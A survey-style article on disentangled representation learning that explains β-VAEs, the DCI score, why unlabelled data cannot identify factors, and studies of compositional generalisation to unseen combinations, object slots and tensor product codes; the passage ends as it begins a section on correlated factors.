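# Disentangled representations beyond their training data: new conditions, non-image data and learning from sparse interactions

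## Factors, codes and the kinds of shift

A disentangled representation is an encoding of data that stores each underlying property of the data in a separate part. Machine learning researchers call these properties generative factors. For example, a drawing program might produce a red heart near the left edge of a black square, or a blue oval in the middle. The generative factors of its pictures are shape, colour and position, because those three choices determine each picture.

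A model receives only the pixels. Its encoder, usually a neural network, maps the picture to a short list of numbers called a code, and each number is a latent. A second network, the decoder, maps the code back to a picture. The code is disentangled if one latent varies only with shape, another only with colour, and so on. It is entangled if, for example, every latent changes a little when the heart turns from red to blue. An entangled code need not lose information, since the colour may still be exactly recoverable from all the latents together, though not from any single one.

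A factor may need a block of latents rather than just one. For example, an angle of 359 degrees is close to an angle of 0, but a single number on a line cannot reproduce that closeness. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, found that their model spread the rotation of a shape over two latents, which behaved roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. If a picture contains two shapes, each with its own colour and position, a common design reserves one block, called a slot, for each object.

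These codes are attractive because they may let a model recombine familiar factors in new ways. A simulator that picks shape, colour and size independently can draw a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. Higgins and colleagues argued that a model with separate latents for these three factors could apply what it had learned about one to new settings of the others. Most of the early evidence came from small synthetic image sets, which make it easy to control the factors, but results from them are hard to generalise.

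### The variational autoencoder and β

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), from which most of the early methods for learning disentangled codes without labels descend. The model assumes that each observation $x$ arose in two steps. First a code $z$ came from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior; then $x$ came from a distribution $p(x|z)$ that depends on the code. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, so each latent has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the rest. The decoder supplies $p(x|z)$. The encoder runs the other way and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent, which is to say a bell curve of plausible values. Together these curves make up $q(z|x)$. Training adjusts both networks to raise

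$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \; - \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term rewards reconstruction: draw a code from the encoder's bell curves, decode it, and score how probable the decoder makes the original picture. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it puts a price on every departure from the prior. For a single latent the price is

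$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right).$$

A latent with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every picture carries no information and adds no penalty. If a latent has $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ for some picture, it specifies a value quite precisely and adds a penalty of about 2.3. The whole expression never exceeds the log-probability of the picture under the model, so raising it is a sensible way to fit the data.

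Higgins and colleagues changed one thing. They multiplied the KL term by a number β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

They started by seeking the best reconstruction subject to a cap on the KL term, and β is the multiplier that enforces the cap. With β = 1 the model is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4 the latent in the example above adds about 9.2 to the loss through the KL term, so using it lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. Raising β therefore reduces how much information passes from the encoder to the decoder. Reconstructions get blurrier, and factors that alter only a few pixels tend to drop out of the code.

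Why a narrow channel should also sort the factors into separate latents is less obvious. Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\right] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first part is the information the code carries about the picture. The second is the distance between the overall distribution of codes, $q(z)$, and the prior. Since the prior's latents are independent, pressure to reduce the second part pushes the learned latents towards independence too. Higgins and colleagues hypothesized that this would lead to disentanglement. They also noted that independence alone is not enough, because classical methods such as principal components analysis (PCA) can produce independent axes that don't line up with any factor.

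To test the idea, Higgins and colleagues drew 737,280 black-and-white pictures, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions. This set, dSprites, became a standard benchmark. To score a model, they held one factor fixed within pairs of pictures, let the others vary, and measured how often a linear classifier could identify the fixed factor from the average differences between latents. A β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2%, the plain VAE 61.6% and PCA 84.9%. As β increased, the score rose and then fell, because a channel too narrow for all the factors forces them to share latents. Although training was unsupervised, finding a good β required either some labels or a person looking at decoded pictures.

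### Scoring a code

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a more detailed score, which later papers call DCI after its three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It needs data with known factors. With the encoder frozen, one trains a regressor for each factor to predict it from the latents, and reads off how important each latent was for each prediction. The result is a grid of importances $R_{ij}$, latents down the side and factors along the top. Here is an invented one, with four latents, three factors, and importances that sum to 1 for each factor:

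| | Shape | Colour | Horizontal position | Disentanglement of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Latent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unused |
| Completeness of the factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Disentanglement looks along the rows. Divide each row by its sum to get shares $P_{ij}$, and compute

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij},$$

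where $K$ is the number of factors. This is one minus the entropy of the row. A latent that matters for a single factor scores 1, and a latent that matters equally for all factors scores 0. Latent 2 serves two factors of three, so its entropy is $\log_3 2 \approx 0.63$ and its score 0.37. The overall figure weights each latent by its share of the total importance, so the unused latent drops out and the code as a whole scores about 0.58. Completeness applies the same formula down the columns, with the number of latents as the base of the logarithm, and is high when a single latent captures the factor. Informativeness is the prediction error. In the invented example that error could be zero, because latents 2 and 3 together may fix colour and position exactly.

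A disentanglement score depends on the regressor as well as on the code, so comparing scores between papers means little unless they used the same regressor. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on pictures of a teapot and measured each with two regressors. The plain VAE scored 0.67 with a sparse linear regression and 0.86 with random forests, while a β-VAE scored 0.66 and 0.90.

DCI is still in use, for instance in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), but its scores can mislead. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual scores on artificial encoders whose true quality they knew in advance. For one encoder that mixed all the factors linearly, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of latents per factor grew from 1.5 to 10, though the code remained just as mixed.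 Correlation between the factors lowered the score. A low DCI score may therefore be due to correlated data, and a high one to a very wide code.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The pair of mixed latents in the table is exactly what unlabelled pictures cannot rule out. Let colour and horizontal position each be a number, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let both be independent standard Gaussians. Plot many pictures as points on a plane with these two axes, and they form a round cloud. Now turn the plane by 45 degrees:

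$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, which equals $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. But a picture with colour 1 and position 0 now has the code (0.71, 0.71), and changing only the colour changes both entries.

Suppose one model has the code $z$ and a decoder $g$. A second model has the code $u$, which is $z$ rotated by 45 degrees, and its decoder reverses the rotation before applying $g$. Both models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of unlabelled pictures can favour the first over the second, even though the first is disentangled and the second is as mixed as it could be. Eastwood and Williams had already noted that this symmetry limits their own score, because it makes disentanglement and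 completeness depend on an arbitrary rotation, although informativeness stays meaningful.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved the general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one remappings that leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The proof extends the rotation trick. Each factor is passed through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then converted to a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian variables are rotated with a matrix that has no zero entries, and the first two steps are then undone. Giving the factors a uniform distribution, or one of any other shape, doesn't rule out these remappings, because the decoder can compensate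 for any distortion they introduce.

The example lacks identifiability, a guarantee that any model that fits the data perfectly also recovers the true factors, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling the latents. If $g$ turns the factors $z$ into pictures and $f$ is the encoder, then $f(g(z))$ should only reorder and rescale $z$. Here it rotates $z$, so the guarantee fails.

The theorem concerns learning with no assumptions about the model or the data, but every working method makes some. For example, the standard VAE encoder outputs bell curves aligned with the axes of the code, and when their widths differ between latents, a rotated code no longer fits that form. The encoder therefore favors certain axes, which may or may not match the true factors. Joshi and colleagues list several kinds of extra structure for which proofs of identifiability now exist, including auxiliary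 information about each observation, order in time, and restricted classes of models. Actions that change only a few factors are another kind.

Locatello and colleagues followed the proof with an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 small convolutional networks with ten latents each: six VAE variants, each at six regularisation strengths, on seven image sets, with 50 random seeds for every setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

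Lucky runs are hard to recognise without labels, because reconstruction error and the other quantities available without them showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also used labelled data to choose a setting, then tested whether it transferred. On the same image set, with the same score and a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different image set and to 54.9% when the score also changed, which is barely better than chance.

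They also tested whether disentangled codes make later learning easier. If so, a classifier trained on 100 labelled codes should come closer to the accuracy of one trained on 10,000 when the codes are better disentangled. They found no reliable effect, but warned against reading too much into this because few of their models were reliably disentangled. The warning is fair, and the result leaves open whether a properly disentangled code would help.

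### Four kinds of shift

Those tests used pictures from the same image sets the models were trained on. Data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), a label that covers very different kinds of change. It helps to distinguish these by which step of data generation they affect. The first step sets the values of the factors, and the second turns those values into a picture. A shift in the first step changes which factor values occur, how often, or in what combinations, while a shift in the second changes what a given set of values looks like.

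Suppose a training set contains squares, ovals and hearts at three horizontal positions, except that no heart ever appears on the right:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Beyond the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | training | training | training | unseen value |
| Oval | training | training | training | unseen value |
| Heart | training | training | unseen combination | unseen value |

The cells marked "training" are the support of the training set, the values and combinations that can occur in it. A heart on the right is an unseen combination of seen values. The model has seen hearts and has seen shapes on the right, so in principle it has what it needs to handle this cell. Handling it correctly is compositional generalisation. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues call this combinatorial generalisation in *The role of disentanglement in generalisation*, where they test how well disentangled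 codes support it.

The last column requires extrapolation, which means the model has to continue a pattern past the end of its data. No shape in the training data appears that far over, so recombining familiar shapes and positions can't produce one that does. (A strip missing between left and centre would also hold unseen values, but the model could interpolate from data on both sides.) A code that separates shape from position perfectly could fill the heart-on-the-right cell and still fail in the last column, because the training data doesn't determine how the position latent behaves there.

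The correlation between factors can change between training and test even when no cell of the grid is empty. Suppose hearts occur at all three positions in the training set, but nine in ten are on the left, while in the test set they are equally common at each position. Every test picture closely resembles some training pictures, and only the frequencies differ. Joshi and colleagues give a physical example in which a thermostat ties the temperature of a room to the current in a circuit. A model trained on such data can do quite well with a latent that tracks the two factors jointly, but it does worse when they stop varying together. As the correlation approaches certainty, cells of the grid become empty and the problem becomes the first kind of shift.

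In the fourth kind of shift, the factor values stay the same but the appearance or environment changes. The heart is still red and on the left, but now it is a photograph of a painted heart, a pencil sketch, or the same drawing under dim light. In biology, the usual source is the laboratory, where images of similar cells differ between batches for technical reasons. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that separating such batch effects from biological variation in a large model of cell microscopy improved generalisation. What belongs in this category depends on which factors are listed, because if drawing style is one of them, a new style can be described as an unseen value. The distinction is still useful because a model trained on a single style has had no chance to learn that style can vary.

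### Three meanings of "sparse interactions"

Learning from sparse interactions may be one way to help models handle new combinations, but the phrase has at least three meanings.

In the first, an interaction is something done to the world, and it is sparse if it changes few factors. Pushing a cup, for example, changes its position but not its colour or shape. The rotation argument is much weaker when we can compare pictures from before and after the push, because in a rotated code a change to one factor shows up in several latents. Locatello and colleagues named learning with interactions as a promising way to leave the purely unsupervised setting.

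The second reading concerns the amount of data. The learner observes few actions, or few of the possible combinations of factor values. Each action in such a dataset might change one factor or all of them. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) study a problem of this sort in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, where they train image generators on only part of a plane of positions and test them on the rest.

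The third is about how factors combine in the observation itself. Two objects that stand apart contribute to a picture almost separately, but when one hides the other, the effect of the hidden object's colour depends on where the front object stands. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory on the assumption that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (2022) uses "sparse interactions" more loosely still, for links between the words of an instruction and the attributes of objects.

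From here on, we use "sparse interaction" only in the first sense, an action or outside change that alters few factors. We call the second "limited coverage" and the third "weak concept interaction". The three can occur in any combination. For example, a robot may try thousands of pushes that each move one object, in a scene so cluttered that every object hides part of another.

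## Unseen combinations of familiar factor values

In *The role of disentanglement in generalisation* (2021), Montero and colleagues deleted some combinations of factor values from a synthetic image set, trained on the rest, and tested whether the model could produce the deleted images. Success depended on which combinations they deleted, and hardly at all on how disentangled the code was, even though a model with separate latents for shape and position should be able to draw its first heart on the right by setting one latent to "heart" and another to "right".

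### A missing cell and a missing pair

The easiest condition in Montero and colleagues' study, recombination-to-element, removes a single combination of all the factors from the training set. They divided the range of each of the five dSprites factors (position counts as two) into three bins, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and removed smaller ovals in one corner, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees. The training set still had ovals in that corner at other angles, and squares and hearts there at those angles.

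Recombination-to-range leaves out every training image that has a particular pair of factor values, whatever the values of the other factors. In the main version, no square appeared in the right half of the picture, though squares appeared on the left and other shapes on the right. Removing large squares instead, or squares turned by more than 90 degrees, gave very similar results. The third condition, extrapolation, had no shapes in the right half during training. They ran the same three conditions on 3D Shapes, a set of rendered rooms with six factors: the colours of the floor, the wall and an object, the object's shape and size, and the viewing angle. For recombination-to-range, they left out pill-shaped objects in any colour from one half of the colour range.

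The models were a plain VAE, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and FactorVAE with three strengths of its separate penalty on statistical dependence between latents. Each ran with three random seeds, and the results come from the most disentangled runs. Their DCI scores covered a wide range, but the models with higher scores did no better on the missing pictures. All the models reconstructed the single missing combination and failed in the other two conditions. On dSprites the entangled models were slightly better in the easy condition, because the models with β = 12 tended to draw small ovals as circles.

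The failures did look different depending on how disentangled the model was. When the target was a square on the right, an entangled model tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while a more disentangled model produced a crisp but wrong shape, the one most like a square among those it had seen on the right.

None of these codes was perfectly disentangled, so the failures might have come from the codes. To test this, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and trained a decoder directly on the true factor values. This decoder assigned a higher likelihood to the test pictures than the other models did, but it still failed to draw the pairs of factor values missing from training, and deeper convolutional versions did no better. A perfectly disentangled code is therefore not enough, because the decoder can mix factors that it receives separately.

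They also considered whether plain reconstruction gives a model too little reason to combine factors. In their composition task, the model receives two pictures and an instruction that names one factor. It must redraw the first picture with that factor taken from the second, for example the same position and size but the other picture's shape. Codes trained this way were highly disentangled even with β at 1. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

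| Missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on missing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A pair of values | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| A range of one factor | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

Montero and colleagues concluded that the models generalise by overall similarity. Unlike a missing half-plane of squares, a missing cell surrounded by 242 filled ones is close to many training pictures.

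### The encoder fails too

The decoder trained on true factors showed that decoders fail on missing pairs. It could not show whether encoders do any better, since it had none. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, looked at the latents themselves, using the composition task to get codes disentangled enough for the question to make sense. If the two pictures have codes $z_1$ and $z_2$, the model builds the code of the output as

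$$z_{\text{out}} = z_1 \odot (1 - c) + z_2 \odot c,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $c$ should be close to 1 for the latents to copy from the second picture and close to 0 for the rest. Only one factor changes at a time, so a code that spreads a factor over many latents makes the task harder. The model also had to reconstruct both input pictures, which made its encoder and decoder an ordinary autoencoder that they could test on its own.

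They again removed images of squares on the right side from dSprites and images of the pill in half of its colours from 3D Shapes. They also removed images of cylinders in half of the vertical range from MPI3D, a collection of photographs and renderings of an object held by a robot arm. The typical models they describe had alignment scores above 0.95 on the combinations left in training. On the missing combinations, the same models drew an oval instead of the square, a sphere instead of the pill and a pyramid instead of the cylinder, usually with the correct position or colour.

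The cause was visible in the latents, where the training images formed a grid with each combination of values in its own tight cluster. The encoder should have placed a square on the right, which it had not seen in training, in the empty part of that grid, but it placed it on top of combinations it had seen. The shift was milder on MPI3D, but the unseen combinations were more scattered there and shifted further the more their values differed from the trained ones.

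Two more tests isolated the encoder. In one, an encoder learned to output the true factor values from labelled images, so its code was disentangled by construction. Its outputs for unseen combinations still shifted towards familiar ones. In the other, Montero and colleagues trained a full model on all the data, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with the combinations missing. The errors returned, and only the encoder could have caused them. Together with the 2021 control, these tests show that each half of an autoencoder fails on unseen combinations even when the other half is as good as it could be. Inverting a good decoder might correct a bad encoder, but the good decoder would have to be built first.

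### When models succeeded, and why the literature disagreed

In all these failures, shape was one of the two factors in the missing pair. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. A pixel may be white when a square is at one position and black when a heart is there, and a small shift in position can flip it. This is concept interaction, since the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. Floor colour and wall colour don't interact this way, because they fill different pixels.

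Montero and colleagues therefore excluded combinations of factors that don't interact. The training data from 3D Shapes had no warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls, and the training data from MPI3D had no cylinders or spheres against a salmon background. The models now reconstructed the unseen pictures, and the encoder mapped them to the correct positions in latent space. This is a limited achievement, because a network can learn separate mappings from floor colour to floor pixels and from wall colour to wall pixels without having to learn how two factors combine.

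Shape is also a discrete factor, which could have caused the failure. But CascadeVAE, which has both discrete and continuous latents, still failed on the missing squares. A second alternative, Commutative LieGroupVAE, learns how changes in the factors act on the code. It passed the floor-and-wall test but failed when colour and shape interacted. Interaction is therefore the better explanation, though this comparison includes only two alternative models.

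Earlier papers had reported success, and the choice of held-out pictures seems to explain most of the disagreement. Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, used pictures of a circle that varied only in its two coordinates, and left circles near the centre out of training. Their decoder copies the code to every pixel and attaches the pixel's coordinates, which makes position easy to represent. Montero and colleagues replicated the success, finding that the encoder put the missing circles in the right part of the code. They then used pictures that each showed a triangle or a square, and left out only squares near the centre. The same architecture failed, even though the training pictures included triangles in the centre and squares everywhere around it.

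The other prominent success was *SCAN* (2018), in which Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues generated images from descriptions. Their model could render a room with a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor without having seen that combination. Montero and colleagues objected that it was unclear what the training set had lacked. If it lacked only this full combination and not, say, every white suitcase, the test was of the easy kind. Wall and floor colours also fill different pixels, so the result would not be surprising even if that pair of colours had been missing. Esmaeili and colleagues (2019) reported a model that reconstructed unseen thick sevens and narrow zeros, but Montero and colleagues object that there was no entangled model for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether disentanglement contributed.

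### A scale for the held-out set

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) tested a broader set of 17 learning approaches in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. According to Montero and colleagues, the models had moderate success on some artificial datasets, such as 3D Shapes, but did much worse on more realistic images and in harder conditions. These results are hard to compare with the dSprites results because the two groups removed different amounts of data in different patterns.

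Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scale in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They mark one value of each factor, for example heart for shape, large for size and right for position. The index $c$ is the number of marked values that may occur together in a training picture.

- With $c = 3$ nothing is missing, and the test is an ordinary one.
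- With $c = 2$ only large hearts on the right are missing. Large hearts on the left, small hearts on the right and large squares on the right all remain.
- With $c = 1$ every picture with two or more marked values is missing.
- With $c = 0$ no marked value ever appears, so the test requires extrapolation.

Of the middle cases, only $c = 1$ requires a model to separate every factor from every other. At $c = 2$, a model with one latent for "large heart", which mixes shape and size, can still pass, because the training pictures include large hearts and the model only has to move one to the right. At $c = 1$ that latent doesn't help, because no training picture contains a large heart. Camposampiero and colleagues place the tests of Schott and colleagues at the easy end of the compositional range and the missing pairs of Montero and colleagues at $c = 1$ (counting only the two factors in the pair).

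They then trained more than 5,000 models to name the factor values in pictures from six image sets. The models ranged from simple multilayer networks to vision transformers, and some were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A prediction counted as correct only if it got every factor right. They kept the numbers of training pictures and distinct combinations the same across values of $c$. No model generalised at $c = 0$, and almost all were perfect with nothing missing. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most models scored close to 100% at intermediate values of $c$ above 1, but clearly lower at $c = 1$. Pretraining generally made results worse, and training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't help.

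Building the separation into the network did help. One design gives every factor its own complete network, which adds three to six times as many parameters as the original model has. The Attribute Invariant Network, a smaller design by Camposampiero and colleagues, gives each factor its own first layer and output layer and shares everything between, so errors in predicting colour never change the first layer for shape. It needs 6.4% to 16% more parameters and scored on average 23 percentage points above ResNet-18, a standard network. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers on unseen combinations for MPI3D and three other datasets: puzzle panels (I-RAVEN), rendered cars (Cars3D) and rendered scenes of simple solids (CLEVR).

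| | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 41.6 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Attribute Invariant Network | 54.0 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| One network per factor | 70.8 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 |

These gains are large, but the two improved designs had labels for every factor of interest and still got between 24% and 56% of the answers wrong, depending on the image set. They also only had to name the factors, not generate the unseen image.

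### Reading a code with few labels

A disentangled code could fail to support reconstruction and still be useful to a later model that predicts factors from it. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) tested this in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*. They trained encoders without labels on a random tenth of the combinations in dSprites and in the real photographs of MPI3D. Then they froze each encoder, fitted linear probes on as few as 100 labelled training images, and scored the probes on the other nine tenths of the combinations.

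Raising β increased the usual disentanglement scores but lowered the probes' accuracy on new combinations. In most cases β = 0 worked best, which removes the KL term and with it the pressure meant to separate the factors. The probes often did better on the layers just before or after the latents than on the latents themselves. None of four common disentanglement scores, including DCI, was positively related to generalisation on dSprites.

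Xu and colleagues compared these codes with an "emergent language", in which one network encodes the picture as a message of about ten symbols and a second network rebuilds the picture from it. The vocabulary contains a few hundred initially meaningless symbols. Because linear probes work poorly on raw symbols, the researchers applied them to the second network's summary of the message instead. With 100 or 500 labels on dSprites, this summary gave better predictions than any layer of the disentanglement models. On MPI3D, its advantage grew when the unlabelled training data shrank from 10% to 5% of the dataset. Forcing messages to a fixed length and choosing symbols without randomness removed part of the benefit.

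Training on a random tenth of the combinations is a milder test than it sounds, closer to the missing cell than to the missing pair. Each picture in this version of dSprites has 78 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one factor, so about eight of them should be in the training set, where every shape also appears at every position many times. Disentanglement pressure therefore did not help even when the training set contained many similar pictures. The emergent language was not tested on a missing pair in these experiments.

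### Codes built from symmetries

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, defined disentanglement through transformations of the world. Moving a shape is one kind of transformation and turning it is another. The code is disentangled if each kind acts on its own part and leaves the rest alone. In the linear version, each transformation corresponds to a fixed matrix. If $M$ is the matrix for "one step to the right", an encoder $f$ should satisfy

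$$f(\text{picture moved one step}) = M f(\text{picture}).$$

An encoder with this property is equivariant. It seems well suited to missing combinations because the same rule moves both squares and hearts. To get the code of a square on the right, one can start from the code of a square on the left and apply $M$ until the square is on the right. Tonnaer (2023) argues in *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour* that this structure doesn't depend on which combinations the data contain.

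Tonnaer's experiments examined the likelihood the model assigned to the missing combinations, the reconstructions, and whether the encoder stayed equivariant. With enough of the combinations in training, the encodings followed the equivariance rule quite well even for unseen ones. The decoders still often failed to reconstruct the unseen combinations correctly, and Tonnaer concludes that disentangled models generalise poorly in practice. The encoder result is better than the one Montero and colleagues obtained a year earlier. This may be because a symmetry-based method can learn from how one image transforms into another, but the two studies also used different image sets and left out different combinations.

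### Object slots

Ordinary autoencoders represent the whole picture in one code. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a module that divides the picture among slots. The slots start out interchangeable and compete over several rounds for parts of the picture, until each represents one object. A decoder then draws each slot's contribution separately and combines the results using masks that show which slot accounts for each pixel.

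Most tests of such models rearrange known objects in a scene. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, went back to the harder matter of new properties for a single object. They removed half of the pill's colours from 3D Shapes, the condition that had defeated the earlier models, and half of the heart's rotations from dSprites. The comparison model was a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE with one code for the whole picture. The numbers are summed squared errors over pixels:

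| | Pill colours, training | Pill colours, missing | Heart rotations, training | Heart rotations, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 1.63 | 9.76 | 1.50 | 3.06 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | 18.66 | 180.34 | 7.10 | 14.20 |

The slot model solved the pill test, since its error was below 20 and errors that small are usually invisible on 3D Shapes. On the heart test its error was 3.06, well below the 10 that Montero and colleagues give as the visible threshold for dSprites. They report that the model got the shape and angle right but still drew the heart badly, and they suspected that small details were the cause. For example, the notch of a heart turned to a new angle is a pattern of pixels that appears nowhere in the training data.

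To test this, Montero and colleagues made a new dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes built from five equal squares. All pentominoes have straight edges and right angles, so when one shape lacks some rotations, the others still supply edges and corners at those angles. They removed half the rotations of four shapes and trained a simplified model with a single slot, which has to separate the figure from the background. Its error was 1.11 in training and 2.15 on the missing rotations, compared with 5.30 and 10.55 for the Wasserstein autoencoder. The slot model could also draw pentominoes left out of training entirely, with an error of about 2.5 when one or three shapes were left out and 6.37 when six were. Montero and colleagues call this extrapolation, though a new pentomino is still an arrangement of familiar edges and corners.

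The code behind these good drawings was not usefully disentangled. A linear classifier could not identify the shape from it, and a nonlinear one reached 97.7% on familiar combinations but only 49.9% on the missing rotations, which the same model had reconstructed well. The model therefore recombined factors without much disentanglement, the reverse of the 2021 result. The evidence is thin because each test used only one random seed. It also seems to conflict with *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023), whose experiments suggest that compositional generalisation does not emerge naturally in Slot Attention and requires a structured decoder and extra training on new combinations of slots. The two results may still be compatible, since a model can recolour one pill correctly and fail to put two objects together.

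### Codes built from tensor products

Another proposal keeps the factors recoverable but gives up the idea that each must have its own latents. A tensor product representation describes an object as a set of roles, such as shape and colour, each bound to a filler, such as heart or red. Roles and fillers are vectors. One multiplies each filler $f_j$ by its role $r_j$ to get a grid of numbers, and adds up the grids:

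$$T = \sum_j f_j r_j^{\top}.$$

Suppose shape has the role $(0.6, 0.8)$ and colour the role $(0.8, -0.6)$, while heart is the filler $(1, 1)$ and red is $(1, -1)$. A red heart becomes

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

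All four entries depend on both factors, so the code is entangled entry by entry. But multiplying $T$ by the shape role gives back exactly $(1, 1)$, and multiplying it by the colour role gives $(1, -1)$. This works because the two roles are perpendicular and have length 1. For other linearly independent roles, multiplying by a slightly different set of vectors recovers the original vectors.

Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, trained an autoencoder whose codes, called Soft TPRs, only have to lie close to an exact tensor product. It learned from pairs of pictures that differ in one factor, with each pair labelled to show which factor differed. After conversion to exact tensor products, the codes had a DCI score of 0.83 on MPI3D, compared with 0.48 for the best of seven other methods. On 3D Shapes, one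 of those methods scored higher, with 0.96 against 0.93. With 100 labelled examples from MPI3D, a model that predicted factor values from the Soft TPR reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.21 for the best other method. These results are good for disentanglement and for learning from few labels, but the experiments with missing pairs show that neither is evidence that a model can recombine familiar factor values.

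Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, tested missing pairs. Their attention layer looks up an object by one of its role–filler bindings, extracts the filler of another role, transforms it and binds it to a role in the output. They gave it the composition task with three pairs removed in turn: large shapes on one side of the picture, squares on one side, and red squares. In some tests an input contained a missing pair, and in others both inputs were familiar and only the correct answer was new. Averaged over five seeds, one layer of TPR-Attention had a lower loss than one layer of ordinary attention or of a residual network. Its loss was still lower when they modelled interacting factors by adding a component to the code that mixed two of the factors.

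The setting favours the method, though. The layer received the true factor values rather than images. Each role was a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which turns the tensor product into a table with one row per factor, so these codes were about as disentangled as a code can be. The mixing was also a formula applied to the factor values, which is much simpler than the way a shape and its position produce pixels. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz name a learned image encoder as the next step and cite *Lost in Latent Space* among the evidence that models can recover disentangled factors from images. The models in *Lost in Latent Space* did so for combinations in their training sets, but their encoders mapped images of the missing pairs to the wrong place in the latent space.

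## Correlated factors, changed appearance and real images

A training set can include every combination of factor values and still lead to an entangled code, because some combinations may be much more common than others. Suppose objects are large or small and red or blue, in these proportions:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 45% | 5% |
| Small | 5% | 45% |

A VAE treats its latents as independent. If one latent stores size and another stores colour, the model can match the overall shares of large objects and red objects, which are both one half, but it then has to generate all four combinations equally often. Half its probability goes to small red and large blue objects, which together make up a tenth of the data. It gives each picture's combination a log-probability of $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$, while the true proportions would give an average of $0.9 \ln 0.45 + 0.1 \ln 0.05 = -1.02$.

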